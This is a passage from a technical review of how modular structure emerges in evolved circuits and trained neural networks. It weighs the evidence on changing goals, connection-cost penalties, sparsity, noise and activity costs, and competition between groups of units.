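The circuits' modules help explain this. A typical mutation in a circuit evolved under changing goals disturbed the other modules about a quarter as much as a mutation in a circuit evolved under a fixed goal. *How evolution learns to generalise* later connected this kind of readiness to generalisation in machine learning, where a system also has to do well on cases it hasn't seen.

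### Whether nature changes its goals this way

The theory depends on how real environments vary, which is largely unknown. In a simulation, researchers can switch every 20 generations between two goals that share parts, and continue indefinitely. A real population may have to maintain its spare gates through thousands of generations of the same conditions, or through changes that share no parts with earlier conditions.

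Defenders reply that shared subproblems are everywhere. Parter and colleagues note that cells in every tissue have to stick to their neighbours and exchange signals, though the signals differ between tissues, and that proteins combine a limited set of functions such as binding and catalysis. The goals also don't have to change in a regular sequence over time. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity*, from the same group, describes populations in neighbouring places with different goals. When local populations occasionally died out, modular circuits evolved, because immigrants with modular circuits could adapt faster to the empty places.

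These examples make the premise plausible but don't show how often it holds. The same three researchers looked for direct evidence in bacteria (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007, *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*). They ranked 117 species by how variable their habitats are, from those that depend entirely on a host to those that live in soil. Species from more variable habitats tended to have more modular networks of chemical reactions, with a correlation of 0.63. The correlation fell to 0.24 after they controlled for network size, but it remained statistically significant.

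They also compared two related species. *E. coli* moves between animals and the outside world and has separate pathways for making histidine and purines. *Buchnera* lives inside aphids, where its task of supplying amino acids doesn't change. It has partly merged the two pathways, as we would expect if modularity declines under a fixed goal.

The correlation disappeared when Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis for 115 of the species. It was 0.31 with an early version of the reaction database but −0.03 with a newer and more complete one, so the original pattern probably came from missing reactions. Even a solid correlation would have been hard to interpret. *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* points out that modular species could colonise more habitats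 because they adapt more easily. A habitat can also be variable without presenting the same subproblems again. The *Buchnera* case is still a good illustration, but it is a single pair of species.

Other explanations for modularity don't require changing goals. The best known is that connections take resources to build and maintain. Another is the way mutations work. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, including Alon, found in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (2013) that the usual way of simulating a mutation, adding a random number to the strength of an interaction, doesn't lead to modularity except in special situations. If the mutation rule matters that much, some of the difference in modularity between nature and simulation may be unrelated to goals.

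### What changing goals become in gradient descent

A language model may train on a recipe, a legal contract and some program code in one small batch and on other kinds of text in the next, so in a sense its goal changes at every step. But each step moves the weights only slightly, and many steps together have roughly the same effect as training on the average of all the tasks. Kashtan and colleagues use the same averaging to solve their model for the case where goals switch very quickly.

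In that model, averaging the two goals leads to the same modular solution as alternating them, because one matrix satisfies both. This doesn't hold for circuits, since averaging the AND goal and the OR goal would require two different outputs for the same input, which no circuit can give. Kashtan and colleagues list this difference as a limitation of their model.

Language models avoid the conflict because the input usually shows which task it belongs to. The network can keep AND and OR side by side and use whichever one the input requires. Since it never has to rewire, being quick to rewire gives it no advantage, and the mechanism in the worked example doesn't apply. If mixed data favours modules, it must be for another reason, for instance because learning a shared part once takes less training than learning it twice, or because tangled tasks interfere with each other.

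Simulations of evolution suggest that having to meet several demands at once can produce modules. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* describes simulated gene networks that evolved first to produce one pattern of gene activity, then to produce a second pattern as well. Modularity rose once selection required both. In *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011) similarly argue that modules in metabolism may be a by-product of having to live on several different sets of chemicals.

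Training on several tasks at once with gradient descent seems to have less effect on modularity. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained networks to compute five functions of two numbers simultaneously, such as $a+b$, $ab$ and $a(a+b)$, with a separate output for each. The tasks overlap by design, since $a(a+b)$ contains $a+b$. The researchers scored how concentrated each important weight's influence was on one task. Without a penalty on the weights, the median score rose only modestly during training and ended at 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28 in the three hidden layers. With a strong penalty that pushed weights towards zero, the median in the deepest layer reached 0.88. In these networks, most of the specialisation came from the penalty rather than from the mixture of tasks.

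### Attempts to reproduce the effect

A group at the 2022 AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's retina experiment. They used an evolutionary algorithm like the original, but with a simpler rule for choosing parents. The networks did not become modular under either fixed or changing goals, and varying the mutation rate, population size and selection rule didn't change this. The group didn't attempt the logic circuits, so the failure counts against only the retina half of the 2005 result, and it may be due to some detail they left out. Still, an effect that is supposed to explain modules throughout biology shouldn't depend on how a simulation picks parents.

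The group's explanation was that two goals are too few. If the same two goals keep alternating, evolution can find a non-modular network that needs very few changes to switch between them. This fits Parter and colleagues' finding that populations can learn to switch quickly without modules. The proposed remedy is to draw goals from a large set with shared subproblems and never repeat one, so that a non-modular network tuned to one switch would be useless for the next.

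They also proposed a version for gradient descent. An image network receives two handwritten digits, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and has to output $aM_1 + bM_2$. The experimenter changes $a$ and $b$ every so often but doesn't give them to the network as input, so only its errors reflect the change. The network always has to recognise the two digits, and only the way it has to combine them varies.

One reader of the proposal ran a small trial. Some networks trained on the plain sum throughout, while others trained with changing $a$ and $b$ for 90 passes through the data and then on the plain sum for the last 10. To test for modules, the experimenter replaced one digit in the image and measured how much the network's activations changed relative to their size. In a network with a separate module for each digit, many activations should stay the same. The average change was 0.68 with the fixed goal and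 0.55 with changing goals, over about four runs of each. Once or twice, a network with changing goals failed to learn anything. The difference is in the predicted direction, but the experimenter wasn't satisfied with the measure. A network whose activations respond less to any change of image would also get a lower number.

The goals themselves have a weakness too. The network in the trial had two units just before its output. Suppose that they hold $h_1 = M_1 + M_2$ and $h_2 = M_1 - M_2$ instead of one digit each. Then

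$$aM_1 + bM_2 = \frac{a+b}{2}\,h_1 + \frac{a-b}{2}\,h_2,$$

so the network can follow any change in $a$ and $b$ by adjusting two output weights, exactly as many as if each unit held its own digit. At that layer, these goals give no advantage to keeping the digits apart. A sharper test would change the question about one digit only, say from its value to its parity, much as Parter and colleagues changed XOR to EQ in one half of a circuit. A network with separate units could then leave everything to do with the other digit alone, while one with mixed units would probably have to change both.

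## The cost of connections

Changing goals can explain modules only where real goals change often enough and keep sharing parts. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested an explanation that works even when the goal is fixed. An animal has to grow and maintain its nerve fibres and send signals along them, and longer fibres use more resources and delay the signals. If selection favours wiring that uses fewer resources, modules might appear as a by-product, whether or not they help the animal adapt. Neuroscientists had suggested this as early as 1899, but nobody had tested it with simulated evolution.

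### The retina with and without a cost

Clune and colleagues reused the artificial retina and kept the goal fixed: the network had to answer yes only if both halves of the image showed a target. The networks had three hidden layers of at most 8, 4 and 2 units, and populations of 1,000 evolved for 25,000 generations. In 50 runs, selection depended on performance alone. In another 50, it also favoured a low connection cost,

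$$C = \sum_{(i,j)} \|r_i - r_j\|^2,$$

where the sum runs over all connections and $r_i$ is the position of unit $i$. Inputs and outputs had fixed positions, and the simulation placed the hidden units wherever they made $C$ smallest. Performance still mattered more, because the cost entered only a quarter of the comparisons between networks.

| | Performance only | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
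| Correct answers (median) | 98% | 100% |
| Q (median) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs whose best two-way division separates left inputs from right | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one unit that perfectly answers each half | 0% | 39% |
| Generations to adapt from "both halves" to "either half" (median) | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either half" to "both halves" (median) | 222.5 | 12 |

For the last two rows, the researchers took networks that had reached a perfect score, changed the goal and let 1,000 copies of each evolve. The connection cost still applied after the change and may account for some of the speed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the structure the networks started with.

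Oddly, the extra constraint improved performance. Getting 50 perfect networks for the first goal took 320 runs without the connection cost and 110 with it. Clune and colleagues suggest this is because networks with fewer connections have fewer numbers to get right. They also searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks throughout, including tangled ones with high connection costs, so selection for performance alone puts no pressure on a population to leave the tangled region. The perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, however, were modular.

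A cost on length might create modules just because the left pixels sit next to one another. When the researchers shuffled the positions of the inputs to check this, median Q was 0.35, not significantly different from the result with the inputs in order. A cost on the number of connections, ignoring length, also raised both modularity and performance. Replacing the cost with a random number as the second selection target raised neither. Making mutations that remove a connection ten times as common as mutations that add one didn't help either, and didn't even make the networks sparser.

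With a fixed goal, the connection cost produced about as much modularity as changing goals did at the most favourable rate of change. Combining the cost with changing goals produced more modularity than either did alone.

### Which connections a cost removes

Suppose a task consists of two independent subproblems, each with 4 inputs and 4 hidden units. Connecting every input to every hidden unit takes $8 \times 8 = 64$ connections, while connecting inputs only to the hidden units for the same subproblem takes $2 \times (4 \times 4) = 32$. With $g$ subproblems of $n$ inputs and $n$ hidden units each, the numbers are $g^2n^2$ and $gn^2$, so splitting the network divides the number of connections by $g$.

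But a network can also get from 64 connections to 32 without becoming modular. If it loses 32 at random, about half of the remaining ones still cross between the subproblems, and Q for the division into subproblems is

$$2\left(\frac{8}{32} - \frac{1}{4}\right) = 0.$$

If the network loses exactly the 32 connections that cross between groups, each group keeps 16 and Q is $2(16/32 - 1/4) = 0.5$, the maximum for two groups. A cost on the number of connections is the same in both cases, but performance differs. When the subproblems are independent, the network can lose every crossing connection and still do the task, while losing connections inside a group may stop it from solving a subproblem. So the cost makes the network sparse, and the task determines whether the remaining connections fall into groups.

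Clune and colleagues also found that the cost raised Q on a task that doesn't divide into parts, which seems to contradict this. The answer depended on whether any four of the eight pixels were on, and Q rose less than on the ordinary retina task. Chance probably explains part of the rise, because a sparse network tends to have a higher Q than a dense one even when its wiring is random. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports that in random networks of ten nodes, the best Q averaged 0.28 with 20 connections and 0.14 with 50. The difference vanished when each network was scored relative to randomised copies of itself. Clune and colleagues didn't make this correction, so the gap between 0.18 and 0.42 overstates the effect of the cost. The networks separated left from right inputs in 56% of runs, which is better evidence because chance clusters would rarely follow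 the two halves of the retina.

The same work on sparseness also tested how much sparsity adds to the rise in modularity when simulated gene networks have to produce a second pattern of activity. The simulation biased mutations so that networks kept between 20% and 70% of their possible connections. Networks with 30% of the connections started out no more modular than randomised copies and ended 2.6 standard deviations above them. Networks with 70% also became modular, but reached only 1.3 standard deviations. Sparsity was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for modularity, but it roughly doubled the effect of having to produce a second pattern. Because biased mutation made these networks sparse, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of selection against connections.

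A network's connection cost can also fall without the network becoming more modular. *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026) describes recurrent networks that evolved to predict a chaotic system. Selection rewarded only good predictions, yet the networks' connection cost fell steeply while their modularity stayed within a narrow range.

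### Sparse networks without a cost

Friedlander, Alon and their co-workers found that adding random numbers to the strengths of interactions doesn't usually lead to modules. They also tried multiplying the strengths by random numbers, which is closer to biology. A mutation in a protein changes its binding energy by a roughly additive amount, and binding strength depends exponentially on that energy, so the effects of successive mutations on strength multiply.

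In the simplest example of Friedlander and colleagues, an organism has two interaction strengths, $x$ and $y$, and is perfectly fit whenever $x + y = 1$. If mutations add to or subtract from the strengths, populations reach this line and spread out along it. If mutations multiply the strengths, populations gather near the line's ends, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, where one interaction has almost disappeared, because weaker interactions change in smaller steps. A mutation that multiplies a strength by 1.1 changes a strength of 1 by 0.1, but a strength of 0.01 by only 0.001. A weak interaction therefore tends to stay weak, and an interaction of exactly zero can never come back. This holds even if mutations are as likely to strengthen an interaction as to weaken it.

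Again, the goal determines whether the sparse networks are also modular. In a larger model, two matrices $A$ and $B$ represent two successive layers of interactions, and their product has to equal a goal matrix $G$. If each input should affect only its own output, $G$ is diagonal, and under the multiplying rule both layers evolve to pass each signal along its own path. If every input should affect every output, the layers still acquire as many zeros as they can, but the network has no separate modules. For 3 by 3 matrices, six of the 18 entries become zero, for example in two triangular matrices.

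Clune and colleagues, by contrast, found that frequently removing connections didn't make networks sparse. The results probably differ because a lost connection in their simulation could return at full strength in a single mutation, whereas under the multiplying rule an interaction near zero would need many favourable mutations in a row to recover.

Gradient descent is more like the adding rule because it adds an adjustment to each weight, and a weight near zero can usually move as easily as a large one. Researchers who want sparse networks therefore add a penalty for connections to the loss.

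### Penalties on weights, and pruning

The usual form is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_i c(w_i),$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ measures the errors on the task, $c$ is the cost of one weight and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The choice of $c$ makes a large difference. Take a unit whose two incoming weights have to add up to 1, as in Friedlander and colleagues' example. It can use one connection of strength 1 or two of strength ½.

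| Penalty | $c(w)$ | One weight of 1 | Two weights of ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 (weight decay) | $w^2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| L1 | $\lvert w \rvert$ | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | $\log(1 + \lvert w \rvert)$ | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Count (L0) | 1 if $w \neq 0$ | 1 | 2 |

L2 favours spreading the work over both connections, L1 is indifferent, and the other two favour a single connection.

The choice of penalty can also affect how long modules last. In Kashtan and colleagues' matrix model, an L2 penalty eroded the modules once the goals stopped changing, because it pulled the two entries of each row towards ½. A logarithmic penalty would keep the modular matrix as it was, since any small move away from it along the line of perfect solutions raises the penalty. But it wouldn't reliably create the modules. A row with entries of ½ and ½ could just as well move to the wrong input, because both choices meet the fixed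 goal equally well.

The number of nonzero weights has no useful gradient, because a small change in a nonzero weight leaves that number the same. Pruning gets around this by deleting the smallest weights and training the rest further. But Filan and colleagues found, using image classifiers, that pruning doesn't reliably produce modules.

### Penalties on length

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, brought the length of connections into gradient training with a method they call brain-inspired modular training. They assign each unit a position $x$ within its layer and charge for each weight according to the distance it spans:

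$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{j,k} d_{jk}\,|w_{jk}|, \qquad d_{jk} = A\,|x_j - x_k| + y_*.$$

The sum covers every pair of connected units, $y_*$ is the distance between layers, and $A$ sets how much sideways distance matters. With $A = 0$, the sum becomes an ordinary L1 penalty. The full loss also has a small penalty on biases. Gradient descent alone can get stuck with two strongly connected units at opposite ends of their layers, so every few hundred steps the method swaps the positions of two units in a layer if this lowers the penalty. A swap moves all of a unit's weights with it, so the network's output doesn't change.

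In one test, the network had to compute $x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4)$ and $(x_1 + x_3)^3$, which have no inputs in common. It split into two parallel networks, one for each formula. In another, the three outputs were $x_1^2$, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$. The network computed each square in a single unit and reused it. This takes fewer connections than computing the same square separately for several outputs, but it doesn't divide the network into independent modules.

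A third task was addition modulo 59, where the total wraps around as on a clock. The network developed three parallel branches with separate wiring, all of which served this same task. Removing any one of them cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%.

The networks were all small, and the loss in performance varied. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, while the error on one of the formulas rose about tenfold, from a very low level.

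Spatially embedded recurrent networks use a similar cost. In a recurrent network, units feed back into one another over successive time steps. Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, placed 100 such units on a 5 by 5 by 4 grid and trained them with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma \sum_{i,j} |W_{ij}|\, D_{ij}\, C_{ij},$$

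where $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty, $D_{ij}$ is the distance between two units, and $C_{ij}$, the communicability, measures how easily signals pass between them by all possible routes. The networks had to remember a location and then choose the option nearer to it. Their Q rose during training, and rose further than in networks with a plain L1 penalty. Stronger connections tended to be shorter, with a correlation of −0.43 halfway through training, but this had weakened to −0.28 by the end.

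*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* reports a similar pattern in networks with the geometry of a real brain. The networks first developed a spatial layout, then lost part of it as they learned the task. A structure that a penalty on connections produces early in training can therefore partly fade even while the penalty still applies.

### Modules in networks that choose actions

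Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied a length penalty to reinforcement learning. Their agents moved around small grids, in one case to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles, in another to reach the correct one of two keys. A third task had obstacles in three dimensions. The network that chose the moves had two hidden layers of 32 units, and its penalty was

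$$L_{cc} = \lambda_{cc} \sum_{i,j} \log\big((d_{ij} - d_s)\,|w_{ij}| + 1\big).$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two units in neighbouring layers, which lies between 1 and about 1.41. Subtracting $d_s = 0.95$ makes length matter much more, so before the logarithm is applied, the longest connection counts about nine times as much as a straight one of the same strength. The logarithm penalises a few strong weights less than many weak ones, and it gave better-separated modules than L1 for the same performance.

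As $\lambda_{cc}$ grew, the later layers split first, while the first layer still shared its inputs. In the two tasks with obstacles, the networks eventually split completely into one module for each direction of movement. In the task with keys, both modules continued to use the input that identified the correct key, because both needed it. A version of Pong in which the paddle moves along a single line produced only one module. This fits the idea that a connection cost produces separate modules only when the task can be divided.

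When modules appeared, the success rate had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two- and three-dimensional obstacle tasks, but by only 0.8% in the task with keys. With stronger penalties, the networks in the obstacle tasks used less and less information about the obstacles, until they used only the position of the goal. Beyond a further threshold, both performance and sparsity collapsed. The useful range of $\lambda_{cc}$ therefore has an upper limit, and a network can look very modular partly because it ignores some of the task.

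To find the modules automatically, Soligo and colleagues first used an algorithm that searches for a division with high Q. They then merged neighbouring groups as long as this improved a score that combined how much of a group's connection weight stays inside it with how well the division agrees with one based on which units are active together. They tested what the modules did by replacing a module's weights with large negative numbers. In one network, this reduced up and down moves by 95%. In a less heavily penalised network, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%.

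Their training schedule also gives a small test of whether modules outlast the penalty. After the penalised stage, the researchers deleted all weights below 1% of the largest in their layer, held them at zero and trained the rest without a penalty. Performance improved and the modules stayed as separate as before. When they didn't delete any weights, they left the penalty on, because without it all the connections could grow again and blur the modules. The modules lasted because the deleted connections between them couldn't grow back, as they can in ordinary fine-tuning.

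### Whether ordinary regularisation is already a connection cost

Nearly all large networks train with some form of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the network simple. If regularisation already acts as a connection cost, trained networks should be more or less modular without special measures.

Some evidence supports this. L1 is the length penalty with every distance set to the same value, and Sheeran and colleagues' L1 networks also became more modular during training, though less than the spatial ones. Clune and colleagues got modules from a connection penalty that ignored length. In Shi and colleagues' networks, a strong penalty that pushed weights towards zero produced most of the specialisation. Soligo and colleagues found that length added less to the separation of modules as the penalty grew, probably because a very sparse network has few paths left to share.

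The case against this explanation is clearest for L2, the usual penalty for language models. The earlier network that copies two numbers through two hidden units can be modular, with two weights of 1 in each layer, or mixed, with four weights of size $1/\sqrt{2}$ in each layer. The L2 penalty is 2 per layer for both versions, because a rotation doesn't change a sum of squares. The L1 penalty is 2 per layer for the modular version and about 2.83 for the mixed one, so L1 discourages mixing and L2 doesn't.

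Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) make this argument in general form in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. They show that adding noise of a fixed size to the hidden units of a simple network has the same average effect as an L2 penalty. When they trained deeper networks with this noise on four independent functions of four separate inputs, an ideal task for modules, no modules formed. The experiment used noise instead of weight decay, so it is indirect evidence about weight decay in deep networks, but it agrees with the algebra. Modules did form with a penalty that multiplies weights by activity, which they derive from a different kind of noise.

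Liu and colleagues also point out that ordinary penalties stay the same when units in a layer swap places, whereas a neuron's position in a brain affects the cost of its connections. This explains why modules in an ordinary network would be hard to see in a diagram, but not why they would be absent, since Q doesn't depend on where the units are either. Their experiments are more persuasive than this argument. With L1 alone, the network for the two separate formulas became fairly sparse but did not split into modules. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), modularity rose steadily with the strength of a penalty that included distance. When the penalty left out distance, modularity seemed to peak at a lower strength.

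Weight decay is therefore not a connection cost in the relevant sense. An L1 penalty is, but it produces modules less reliably than a penalty that also includes connection length.

### A limit on connections in language models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues imposed a much stricter limit in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

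They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Ablating everything outside a circuit left performance on its task intact, while ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the individual weights that remain have a recognisable role by themselves, which is not true of ordinary models.

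However, a small circuit isn't necessarily a module. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. The other 32 link the components to computations outside the task, so the circuit is barely a module, even though it is unusually easy to understand.

The limit also made the models worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues could recover some of the lost performance by making the models wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. But they had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones because sparse models are very inefficient to train and run.

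## Noise and competition between groups of units

Modules can arise from penalties on a network's connections. They can also arise from pressures on its activity, such as noise in the units, a penalty on strong responses, or competition between groups of units to handle an input.

### Noise in evolved networks

In *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023) evolved Boolean networks. Each node in such a network is either on or off, and a rule determines its next state from the states of a few other nodes. At each step of the simulation, each node had about a 1% chance of being flipped. A network's fitness was how often an output node held the right answer, such as the AND of two inputs, after several steps.

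More than 80% of the networks ended up with an error rate below that of a single node. They did this with error-correcting codes, in which nearly every node helped represent the answer, so the network could recover when one of them flipped. On tasks that combined several simple functions, the networks tended to become structurally modular, with separate codes in separate modules. Both the codes and the modules emerged even though fitness depended only on correct answers.

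The proposed explanation is that a network that tolerates noise also tolerates mutations. Networks with codes survived three successive mutations as often as networks without codes survived one, so evolution could make more changes without destroying what already worked. Gradient descent doesn't use mutations, so if noise also produces modules in networks trained that way, it must do so by another mechanism.

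### Noise that grows with activity

Qian and colleagues found no modules in networks with noise of constant size, and they also tried noise that grows with activity. The networks again had to learn four independent functions of four separate inputs. The noise in each hidden unit had mean zero and variance $\sigma^2|h|^\alpha$, where $h$ is the unit's activation. With $\alpha = 0$, the noise has a constant size. With $\alpha = 1$, its variance is proportional to activity, as in a Poisson process and roughly as in some real neurons. With $\alpha = 2$, the noise is multiplicative, so its typical size is proportional to activity.

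Networks trained without noise also mixed the four inputs. With Poisson or multiplicative noise, the connections separated into four modules, one for each function.

A short derivation shows what the noise adds to the loss. Let hidden unit $j$ feed output $k$ through the weight $W_{kj}$. Noise $\eta_j$ in the hidden units shifts that output by $\sum_j W_{kj}\eta_j$. Because the noise averages to zero and is independent between units, all the cross terms vanish when one squares this shift and averages it, including those between the noise and the network's ordinary error. What remains is $\sum_j W_{kj}^2\langle\eta_j^2\rangle$. Inserting the variance and adding up the outputs gives

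$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_j |h_j|^{\alpha} \sum_k W_{kj}^2.$$

Each unit's penalty is therefore its activity multiplied by the sum of its squared outgoing weights. When $\alpha = 0$, the penalty no longer depends on activity and reduces to the L2 penalty, which neither encourages nor discourages mixing.

The network that copies two numbers through two hidden units shows why activity makes a difference. Let each number be −1 or +1, independently and with equal probability, and suppose that activations can't be negative. Each hidden unit then needs a bias that keeps it at or above zero, and the output layer subtracts that bias. In the modular version, $h_1 = x_1 + 1$ is 0 or 2, so its mean square is 2. In the mixed version, $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ can fall to $-\sqrt{2}$, so the unit needs a bias of $\sqrt{2}$ and its mean square is $1 + 2 = 3$. The squared outgoing weights of each unit sum to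 1 in both versions.

| Noise | Added loss, modular | Added loss, mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Constant size | $2\sigma^2$ | $2\sigma^2$ |
| Poisson | $2\sigma^2$ | $2.83\sigma^2$ |
| Multiplicative | $4\sigma^2$ | $6\sigma^2$ |
| Multiplicative, negative activations allowed and no constants | $2\sigma^2$ | $2\sigma^2$ |

The last row matches one of Qian and colleagues' controls, a linear network without biases, which stayed non-modular even with multiplicative noise.

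In deep nonlinear networks the exact penalty is intractable, so they approximated it by adding up the formula over successive layers. Training with this penalty and no noise also produced modules, though weaker ones when the units' responses levelled off at high input. When the task required mixing two of the signals, the network mixed them in a single layer and kept them apart in the others.

Dropout also fits the formula. Switching a unit off with probability $p$ is noise with a mean square of $ph^2$, so dropout is a form of multiplicative noise. A dropout rate of 5% produced modular connections. This may help explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' image classifiers more clusterable, although near-copies of units could also have contributed.

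Stronger noise gave clearer modules but less accurate networks. The approach also needs a lot of data. For a network to learn that an output doesn't depend on some input, the training examples must be close enough together to show that changing this input has no effect. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples grows roughly as $D\,m^D$ for $D$ independent inputs, where $m$ is the number needed along one dimension, and their experiments also showed exponential growth. If $m$ were 10, four inputs would take about 40,000 examples and eight would take 800 million.

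### Robustness and new combinations

A non-modular network can get the first output right by computing $f_1(x_1) + g(x_2,x_3,x_4)$, where the parts of $g$ cancel to zero. Noise upsets the cancellation, so inputs that should be irrelevant start to cause errors. Qian and colleagues added multiplicative noise to networks trained with their penalty and to networks trained with L2. With enough training data, the networks trained with their penalty made smaller errors, and this advantage appeared at about the same amount of data as the modules did. But the penalty is an estimate of the error that noise causes, so it may also have improved robustness in ways unrelated to modularity.

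They tested generalisation on different networks, which had modules from the start. In these, the two inputs went through separate groups of units before the network combined them. The task was to learn a bell-shaped function of two variables,

$$f(x_1,x_2) = e^{-2(x_1^2 + x_2^2)},$$

from examples in which both variables had the same sign. On examples with opposite signs, the modular networks did almost as well as on the training examples, while fully connected networks did much worse. Each module had learned the square of its own input, up to scale and an added constant, and squares can be added in any combination.

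Two or three of the 20 modular networks learned a different function that fitted the training data but failed outside it. So modules help a network generalise to new combinations but don't guarantee that it will. The experimenters built these modules in, so the experiment doesn't show whether modules produced by noise would help as much.

### A cost on activity

The same arithmetic appears in an older theory that involves no noise. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) start from the facts that real neurons can't have negative firing rates and that firing uses energy. If energy is the sum of squared activations, the copying network uses 4 in the modular version and 6 in the mixed one. They prove that when factors vary independently over symmetric ranges, each unit responds to at most one factor in the non-negative linear code with the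 lowest energy for a given total variance.

In the paper's experiments on small networks, units specialised only when activations were non-negative and both activity and weights were penalised. Removing any one of these conditions left the units mixed, and penalties that encourage sparse activity didn't produce specialisation. A later correction narrows the theory by adding a condition missing from one of the theorems, that the code must be a linear function of the factors. Without this condition the theorem is false, because a nonlinear mixed code can do the same job with half the energy. The evidence for nonlinear networks is therefore experimental.

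Factors don't need to be independent for specialised units to be optimal. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) worked out exactly when such units are optimal in a linear network that has to reproduce its input factors. The answer depends mostly on whether the factors can take extreme values together. Suppose the copying network only receives the pairs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). The two numbers are still uncorrelated, but they are never both at their minimum. The sum $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ now falls only to $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so a mixed unit needs a smaller constant than a specialised one. The mixed code is better because it uses 2 units of energy, while the modular code uses 3.

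In general, specialised units are optimal if, for every set of weights $w$ that mixes two or more factors,

$$\left(\min_i\, w^\top \bar{s}^{[i]}\right)^2 + \sum_{j \neq j'} w_j w_{j'} \langle \bar{s}_j \bar{s}_{j'} \rangle > \sum_j \left(w_j \min_i \bar{s}_j^{[i]}\right)^2.$$

Here $\bar{s}^{[i]}$ lists the factors in example $i$ with their averages subtracted, and each factor's sign is chosen so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. The first term is the squared constant that a mixed unit would need, and the middle term corrects for correlations between factors. The right-hand side is the total for specialised units that do the same work. The total for mixing must exceed the total for specialising for every possible mixture.

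The condition always holds if every pair of factors can take all combinations of its extreme values. If the copying network receives all four pairs of −1 and +1, for example, specialised units are optimal however strongly the two numbers are correlated, unless the correlation is perfect. But in one dataset that Dorrell and colleagues constructed, removing a single example was enough to make mixed units optimal. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) gives a related pair of geometric conditions and proves that when both hold, no other code is better than the modular one. Even then, training is not guaranteed to find the modular code.

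Dorrell and colleagues also tested nonlinear networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. In one task, the network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. Leaving out combinations at the corners, such as the first position in the first region, made the hidden units much more mixed, but leaving out the combinations along the diagonal didn't.

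The theory may also explain why the firing patterns of grid cells, which represent a rodent's location, shift towards rewards in some experiments but not in others. In Whittington and colleagues' simulations, separate units represented location and objects when the objects' positions changed from one environment to the next, but when the objects stayed in the same places, the location units' firing patterns shifted towards them.

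### Competition between groups

Noise and energy costs act on single units. Rossigneux and Haroun instead made groups of units compete for each input. They divided a layer of 512 units in an image classifier into four groups. For every image, the group with the strongest overall response passes its output on, and the network sets the others to zero. They also added a term to the loss,

$$L_{\text{route}} = \big\langle H(q(x)) \big\rangle_x - H(\bar{q}),$$

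where $q(x)$ gives the groups' shares of the response to image $x$, $\bar{q}$ is the average of those shares over many images, and $H$ is the entropy, which is high when the shares are equal. The first part rewards a clear winner for each image. The second rewards equal use of the groups overall. It prevents a runaway effect in which a slightly more responsive group wins more images, learns more from them and ends up winning everything. Neither part uses the images' labels. In the version they preferred, a group can also expand at its neighbours' expense.

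These networks reached 57.8% accuracy on 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, compared with 58.8% for ordinary training. The identity of the winning group carried 0.65 nats of information about an image's class, compared with 0.04 in an ordinary network and a maximum of 1.39 for four groups. Classes in the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a group about three times as often as expected by chance.

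The ablation results are less clear-cut. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that won it most often, then switched off one group at a time. In the later of the two layers with groups, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points on a group's own classes and by 9 on the rest. In the earlier layer, it fell by 22 and 11 points, but an ordinary network divided into four arbitrary blocks showed almost the same 11-point gap there. Groups can therefore predict the class much better than arbitrary blocks do without having much more specialised effects on accuracy.

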